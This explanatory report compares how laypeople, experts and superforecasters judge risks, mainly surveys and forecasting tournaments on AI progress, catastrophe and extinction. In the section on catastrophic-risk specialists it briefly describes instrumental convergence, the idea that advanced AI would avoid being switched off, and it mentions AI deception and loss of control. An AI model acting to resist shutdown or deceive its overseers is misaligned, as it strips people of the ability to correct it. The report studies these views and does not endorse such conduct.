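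A family cannot tell from its own experience whether the vaccine caused a child's autism, because it needs to know how often autism appears in unvaccinated children. Hviid and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, followed 657,461 Danish children and compared the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. The rate of autism among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among the unvaccinated, a difference that chance could explain. They also found no group of children in whom the vaccine raised the risk, and no clustering of diagnoses after vaccination.

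### When a lay warning deserves weight

The value of local knowledge depends on the question, so having it does not by itself separate the good warnings from the bad one. Farmers had watched many sheep over many years and knew from experience how a fenced sheep would behave. Parents know their children at least as well as farmers know their sheep, but whether a vaccine causes autism is a question about rates in a population, which nobody can observe from one household. Residents who suspect a cancer cluster face the same problem.

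Officials had a motive to reassure the public both when laypeople were right and when they were wrong. The British government wanted people to keep eating beef, and some American nuclear officials wanted the 1975 study to show that reactors were safe. Health officials also badly wanted parents to keep vaccinating. That motive is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't make the reassurance false.

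The clearest difference between these cases is whether anyone had tested the disputed assumption. Scientists applied results from clay to peat without checking that caesium behaved the same way in both. The early view of BSE depended on a new disease behaving like an old one, and the estimates for reactors depended on engineers having found every important way that failures could be connected. With MMR, several research teams in different countries compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children and did not find the suspected link. A lay warning therefore deserves more weight when it identifies a specific untested step in the experts' reasoning, and less when people can maintain it only by ignoring the tests. But experiments on BSE took years, and people in 1990 had to decide whether to eat beef before they were finished.

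People can be right to warn of a danger and still estimate its probability badly. Researchers recorded and scored laypeople's numerical forecasts of COVID-19, but almost nobody recorded such forecasts in these cases. Suppose two shoppers gave up beef in 1990, one thinking there was a 5% chance that BSE could kill people and the other a 90% chance. Both acted sensibly, since chicken was easy to buy, and both could later say they had been right, but their Brier scores (lower is better) would be about 0.90 and 0.01.

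The second shopper might give 90% to every alarm, and so be a worse judge than this one case suggests. If four out of 100 alarms are real, that person's average score is 0.04 × 0.10² + 0.96 × 0.90² ≈ 0.78, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Someone who gave each alarm a 4% chance would score about 0.04 and might still have bought chicken.

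## How do experts and the public differ on AI?

People who work on AI are generally much more hopeful about it than the public is, though the two groups share several worries. Experts also disagree widely among themselves about the chance of a catastrophe. Surveys can show who warns about superhuman AI and how widely others share their concerns, but nobody can yet check those warnings against events.

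### Hopes and worries in the United States

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the views of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Pew recruited the adults by randomly sampling home addresses. It looked for experts among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and kept those who lived in the United States and said their work related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as research, so some of these experts may never have built an AI model. Both groups answered the survey between August and October 2024. The table shows some of the results, with the figures for medical care taken from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

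| View | Experts | Public | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% | +52 |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | +50 |
| AI will be good for medical care | 84% | 44% | +40 |
| AI will be good for the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% | +39 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | +4 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |
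| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% | −4 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% | −20 |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% | −31 |

Experts and the public differ most about AI's benefits. They also differ on some harms, especially job loss, but experts worry about false information and bias as much as the public does. In a few cases, experts expect more disruption than the public does. For example, 62% of experts thought AI would leave fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

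Research on other technologies has found that people who distrust an industry tend to see more risk in it. Distrust can't explain much of the gap here, because the experts had hardly more confidence in AI companies than the public did. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in AI companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies, a split like the one among toxicologists.

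The experts' sex also explains a little of their gap with the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. The average was 56%, which implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the average would have been about 50%, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39. Even so, 36% of women who work on AI were optimistic, three times the 12% among women in general.

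Experts were more pessimistic in a more recent survey. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared the views of 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with those of 212 members of the public, collected in 2025. Among the practitioners, 46% thought AI's present effect on society was negative and 51% thought its future effect would be, compared with 83% and 77% of the public. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and most respondents were European, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners or the public in general. Still, they suggest that the optimism of Pew's experts isn't shared across the whole field.

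### Weighing risk against benefit

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) used the psychometric paradigm, the same method as the older studies of 30 hazards. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant saw 15 of them and rated how likely each was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

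The final samples were 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics, mostly in Germany. Brauner and colleagues found the academics through their own networks and from lists of recent authors and speakers. The term "expert" applies only loosely to some of them, since 62 of the 119 described themselves as "well-informed" or as having only basic knowledge.

| Average rating, from −100 to +100 | Experts | Public |
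|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risky | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Useful | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Good overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Even the experts' overall rating was slightly negative, perhaps because the list contained many unpleasant possibilities.

To find out how much weight people gave to risk and benefit, Brauner and colleagues fitted an equation to each group's answers. With the ratings written as fractions, so that 34.7 becomes 0.347, the equations are

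experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Experts gave benefit about 3.2 times as much weight as risk in their overall opinion of AI, while the public gave it about twice as much. If AI came to seem 10 points riskier, an expert would need to see about 3 points more benefit to keep the same overall opinion, and a member of the public about 5.

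This looks like a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, which more evidence about AI would not settle. But the weights explain almost none of the gap in overall ratings. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation gives

−0.101 − 0.195 × 0.347 + 0.623 × (−0.052) ≈ −0.20,

which is almost exactly the public's own −19.7. The experts gave less weight to risk, but they also started from a lower baseline, and the two differences cancel out at the public's ratings. The public therefore had a worse opinion of AI mainly because it saw more risk and less benefit.

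The public also tended to see risk and benefit as opposites. The correlation between a person's average risk and benefit ratings was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. Judging both by one overall feeling, known as the affect heuristic, would produce a strong negative correlation. These results suggest that AI experts rely on this heuristic less than the public does, though the estimate for experts is imprecise because there were only 119 of them.

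Experts and the public largely agreed about which of the 71 developments were more likely than others, with a correlation of 0.73. They disagreed on some, including the most extreme outcomes. The public rated AI destroying humanity and people losing control of it as more likely than the experts did. The experts thought it more likely that AI would improve health, favour certain groups of people and become humorous.

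### Eighteen large-scale risks

People can rate something as risky because they think it likely or because they think it would be terrible. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked about likelihood and impact separately in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). In October 2023 they surveyed about 120 experts and 400 registered US voters on 18 risks, including loss of privacy, a financial meltdown, a terrorist attack with biological weapons, and human extinction. Participants estimated the chance of each "in the next decade or two" from 0% to 100% and rated its impact from negligible to catastrophic.

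Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and gave especially high ratings to deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons. But both groups thought that extinction, the collapse of civilisation and rule by AI were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, and much worse if they happened. Voters still thought these extreme outcomes were more likely than the experts did.

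More than half of each group wanted treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations to manage most of the risks, instead of companies or national governments. Voters were more reluctant than experts to rely on national governments and more likely to want AI development to slow down.

The experts in this survey had all published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, a stricter criterion than Pew's. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 such researchers, and only 118 finished the survey, despite an offer of $50 for ten minutes' work. Those 118 could have been more worried or more relaxed about AI than the rest. The voter sample was also small, and after weighting to match the electorate, it was about as informative as a simple random sample of 140 people.

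### Expecting different technologies

Experts and the public may also be thinking of AI with different capabilities. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026 what they expected AI to do. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected it to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

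More than half of the staff also expected that by 2030 AI could handle four fifths or more of the work they do now, while only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore found that the groups differed about how capable AI would become, with little sign that they had different theories of how its capabilities would affect the labour market.

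Anthropic's staff see new models early, which may help them judge progress. But they also work for a company whose success depends on that progress, and some of them may not be AI experts. The survey shows how much the views of people inside one leading company differ from everyone else's, but we won't know which group is right until 2030.

Low expectations of AI don't seem to reassure people. The American public expects less from AI than Anthropic's staff do, but in other surveys the public is more worried about AI than experts are.

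### Researchers' estimates of extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the best-known estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. They come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at major AI conferences or in journals. Respondents answered one of several versions of the question.

| What would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Answers | Median | Mean |
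|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

News reports usually give the median, or middle answer, of 5%. The mean is three times as high because a minority gave very high answers. If ten researchers answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.4%, much like the real survey. The median describes a typical researcher. But someone who thought each of the ten equally likely to have the right figure should put the risk at 16.4%, because the median ignores how high the highest answers are. Both figures cover disempowerment as well as extinction, so neither is an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

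The answers also break a rule of probability. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI advances of any kind. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances of any kind, the same as in a smaller 2022 survey. Different researchers answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But as a group they gave a higher figure when asked about a specific danger, which suggests that many had no settled estimate.

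The medians have changed little over time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes an even earlier survey with a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. Researchers' views may be stable, or 5% may be a convenient answer for people who think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

Some experts object to the survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in an existential threat. Roughly one in seven of the about 20,000 researchers invited took part. If other sceptics declined for the same reason as Dietterich,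 the published figures are too high. But researchers who worry about extinction may also have been too busy to reply, and we can't tell from the response rate alone which group is missing.

The choice of respondents can matter more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the same question before the event began. These people had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and they answered after more than two further years of AI progress. They also picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and their question was worded slightly differently.

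### Specialists in catastrophic risk

Individual experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, who put it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Both are well-known AI researchers, so a lack of technical training can't explain the difference.

Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in AI, and tested whether they knew the ideas behind warnings about AI. One is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. A system that is switched off can't finish most tasks. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The respondents least familiar with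 such ideas were also the least worried.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so these results don't show that experts would worry more if they read the arguments. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship for people working on the subject, and they were slightly less familiar than the others with ordinary machine learning. There were also probably only seven of them, because all their averages are whole numbers of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example).

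Other groups interested in the subject give similarly high answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, three quarters of whom put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI above 10%. According to Field, only about 40% of respondents in the large surveys of AI authors gave a figure above 10%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed estimates from risk specialists. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk.

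Between September and November 2025, they judged 24 risks for the following five years. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and designing weapons, and 21.0% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. Both estimates fell to about 12% if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

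A catastrophe in these estimates could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. Most such events would fall far short of human extinction. The 18 probabilities can't simply be combined, because one event could count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the outcomes are probably correlated and that nobody on the panel estimated the total. If each probability were 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but only if the outcomes were independent.

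Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Participants gave probabilities only for the risks they knew best, which may have been the ones that worried them most. Forecasting panels have given far lower probabilities, though for much larger catastrophes.

### Asking for worries instead of predictions

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise the practice of asking researchers to predict a catastrophe. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that a single probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked 4,260 researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

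Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came up in 10.6%, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and jobs in 7.1%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people will use it.

The result doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3.4% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers, since they had separate categories for aligning and controlling AI (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. But some answers may be in more than one category, and not everyone in the added categories feared a catastrophe. In Responsible AI UK's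 *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the main coder acknowledges that the categories involved subjective judgment.

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared their results with 2023 surveys of the British public. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Less than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. When choosing from a list of harms, both groups had the same top three, which were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. As in Pew's results, the two groups disagreed more about benefits than about harms.

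### Why the views differ

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%).

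The public probably worries more than experts about many everyday harms partly because it expects to be hurt more by them. About three quarters of both groups in Pew's survey thought AI would reduce the number of jobs for cashiers. Cashiers who believe this will fear for their own income, while experts need not. If that explains the gap, teaching the public more about AI would not remove it, because cashiers who learned more could still lose their jobs.

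Experts are also more likely to see both large risks and large benefits in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and others in which 41% of AI scientists rated both as high, compared with 21% of the public. This helps explain how experts can be optimistic about AI overall and still worry about misinformation.

The split among experts seems to depend more on what they think AI will become. Field found that some see it as a tool that people control, and others as an agent that may resist control. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers about artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Of those who considered it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. As in other fields, beliefs may also affect which jobs people choose, since someone who fears a catastrophe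 has a reason to become a safety researcher.

The surveys don't show whether safety specialists are more or less worried than the public. Voters gave higher odds of extinction than machine-learning authors did, and safety specialists worry more than other experts, but none of these studies separately reported how safety specialists and the public answered the same question.

### What a worry rating can tell us

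Quinnipiac's 73% is the share of people who feel concerned, while the researchers' 5% is a probability, so comparing the two doesn't show that the public thinks extinction is likely. A researcher who sees a 5% chance that everyone dies has good reason to answer "very concerned", since 5% of 8 billion people is 400 million. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could reasonably give the same answer.

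Ratings on a scale have the same limitation. In the German survey, a likelihood rating of 25 on a scale from −100 to +100 does not mean a 25% chance. Researchers also can't calculate a Brier score for concern, because it isn't a forecast of an event. Concern may reflect how much risk a person will accept and whether they trust those in charge, as well as how large they think the danger is.

Worry ratings are useful for comparing answers to the same question. Pew has asked Americans every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 52% were more concerned in June 2026 and 9% were more excited. In 2024 the figures were 51% and 11%, so the balance barely changed over two years of rapid progress in AI. Worry ratings can also show which dangers the same people worry about most, or how two groups react to identical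 wording, as with job loss.

To compare how likely experts and the public think a catastrophe is, researchers have to ask both groups for the probability of the same event by the same date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came closest to doing this, but their question allowed either one decade or two. People's answers about very unlikely events can also change greatly when researchers ask for odds instead of percentages.

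## Whose forecasts about AI have been accurate so far?

Experts and superforecasters have both predicted more accurately than the public on questions whose answers are now known. Both usually expected new AI abilities to arrive later than they did, though a group that expected very fast progress was close to right. Nobody has a track record in forecasting global AI catastrophes, because none has happened.

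### Four months of argument

The fullest comparison of experts and superforecasters comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, though its long-run forecasts are hard to score. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats, including nuclear war and pandemics. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

From June to October, participants refined their forecasts over four stages, discussing them in teams and writing down their reasons. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will forecast.

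Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts below. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
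| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Participants who gave low probabilities argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because people would defend themselves and millions live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to attack. Those who gave high probabilities replied that an AI might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies nobody has invented yet, and that it might need to succeed only once.

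The superforecasters and experts also disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive, but most of the gap between their extinction forecasts came from disagreement about what such an AI would do. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to change the world as much as that would, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

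Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence supporting what they already believed, since decades would pass before a result could embarrass them. Participants who discussed the tournament online also blamed its format. One had waited more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates, and another thought written comments were a poor way to argue about such complex subjects.

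The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about extinction from AI. The often-quoted 3% is the median of 29 people's forecasts.

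The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. It reported that the worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

Despite the gap between their forecasts in the 2022 tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential disasters. A superforecaster could think the danger was small and still think the world was spending too little to prevent it.

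### Percentages and odds

The organisers also surveyed 912 American college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Their AI estimate was between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to give their estimates again by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000.

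With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. A government that acted on the public's estimate would treat the risk as an emergency or do almost nothing about it, depending on how the pollster worded the question.

Neither answer should be taken as the public's real estimate. People who think extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero, or one in a million because it is a common way to say "very unlikely". The researchers also added examples when they switched to odds, and the examples alone could have lowered the answers.

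The effect makes it impossible to tell from these surveys whether the public thinks extinction from AI is more or less likely than superforecasters do. The public's estimate was about five times as high as the superforecasters' when given as a percentage, but far lower than theirs when given as odds. The experts and superforecasters did not answer the odds version. A Forecasting Research Institute researcher, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, expected the format to affect them less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a tenfold drop would reduce the experts' 3% to 0.3%, below the superforecasters' original figure.

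### The first 38 results

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions, which covered nuclear and biological weapons and clean energy as well as AI. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.)

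Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical one at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is strong evidence that the participants forecast better, but not that expertise was the only reason, because the public answered a survey while the participants had months to research the questions and read one another's reasons.

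Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

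Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
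| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no question, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both far worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. But the same improvements in language models probably lay behind all four results, so anyone who failed to foresee those improvements would have been wrong every time. If the results had instead been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

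Experts predicted AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but they were less accurate on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Because experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, their better results on AI may partly reflect general optimism about technology, as well as knowledge of the subject.

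### A panel that answers every month

A tournament records what people thought in one year, while the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people about once a month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists the participants as experts, superforecasters and members of the general public. The 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers.

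The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the survey that followed in May and June.

| Forecast or view | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
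| AI will be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Median chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public expected slower progress in AI than either group did, and less benefit from it. The public also thought a serious accident or attack was much less likely, which doesn't fit the idea that people dislike AI because they expect disasters. They may instead expect AI to do little for them while making jobs or relationships worse.

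The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An expert who changes their mind about the pace of AI progress therefore has reason to change their estimate of this risk.

To forecast the pace of AI progress, the researchers described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would, at the end of that year, choose each description as the closest to reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which needed correcting because a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

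Suppose one panelist is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that half the panel will choose "rapid". Another sees a 50% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 50% chance that nobody does. Both could answer 50%, though they expect very different futures. In an update, *Introducing LEAP* notes that the Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording after critics explained the problem.

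A critic also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. Anyone who expected less had no slower scenario to choose. This objection is now weaker for software, because as of December 2026 the strongest models often finish tasks of that length, but it still partly holds for household robots.

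In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gave the same scenarios to economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Despite these similar forecasts, economists and the public differed on policy. Only 13.7% of the economists supported a government job guarantee, while 71.8% supported retraining workers. The public supported both kinds of policy.

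### Forecasts that events have overtaken

In August and September 2025, LEAP's panel estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven math problems, announced in 2000 with a prize of $1 million each, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave largely similar answers.

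About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed in November, also produced with AI.

The panelists' reasons help explain the error. Many with low forecasts started from the record of one solution in 25 years and argued that AI could apply known techniques but not invent the new concepts that such problems need. Many with high forecasts cited a statement by the head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind that it was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem, but a different company published the solution. Panelists with low forecasts also pointed out that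 the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, but that wait doesn't affect whether AI solved the problem.

A single surprise doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated. They also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less. But other forecasts were wrong in the same direction.

In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of the problems on a very hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was less dramatic than it looks because the score came from only 15 problems. A reader noted that GPT-5.2 solved five of them and that four earlier models had together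 solved three.

The evaluation group METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, where length is the time a task takes a human expert. When the April 2026 survey began, the longest tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time took human experts about an hour and a half. The panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey began and before it closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's forecast for December.

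Some forecasters did not consistently underestimate AI progress. In the survey Epoch AI described, 421 people who follow AI, most of them junior, forecast scores on five tests for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research (1.1 against an actual 1.13) and one of very hard mathematics (40% against 40.7%). It was too high on one software test (88% against 80.9%) and too low on tests of cybersecurity and computer use.

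The same people, who were immersed in AI, predicted the technology well but were worse at predicting what would happen outside the tests. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated how much the public would think about AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

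In that survey, people who thought machines would outdo workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who gave later dates. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting very fast progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 forecasters. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says their worst errors came from expecting too much progress on software and research tests.

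### Moving the dates

Forecasters have also moved up their dates for AI that matches or exceeds people at most work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median forecast in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in a paper published in 2018, to 2047, in a 2023 survey. The review leaves open whether researchers were responding to progress or following an old habit of predicting that such AI is 15 to 25 years away.

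The panel's answers in spring 2026 fit that habit too. It defined artificial general intelligence as affordable AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, or 24 and 21 years away.

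In November 2026, two forecasting groups moved their dates for advanced AI much earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* said that all its authors now expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Another group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW.

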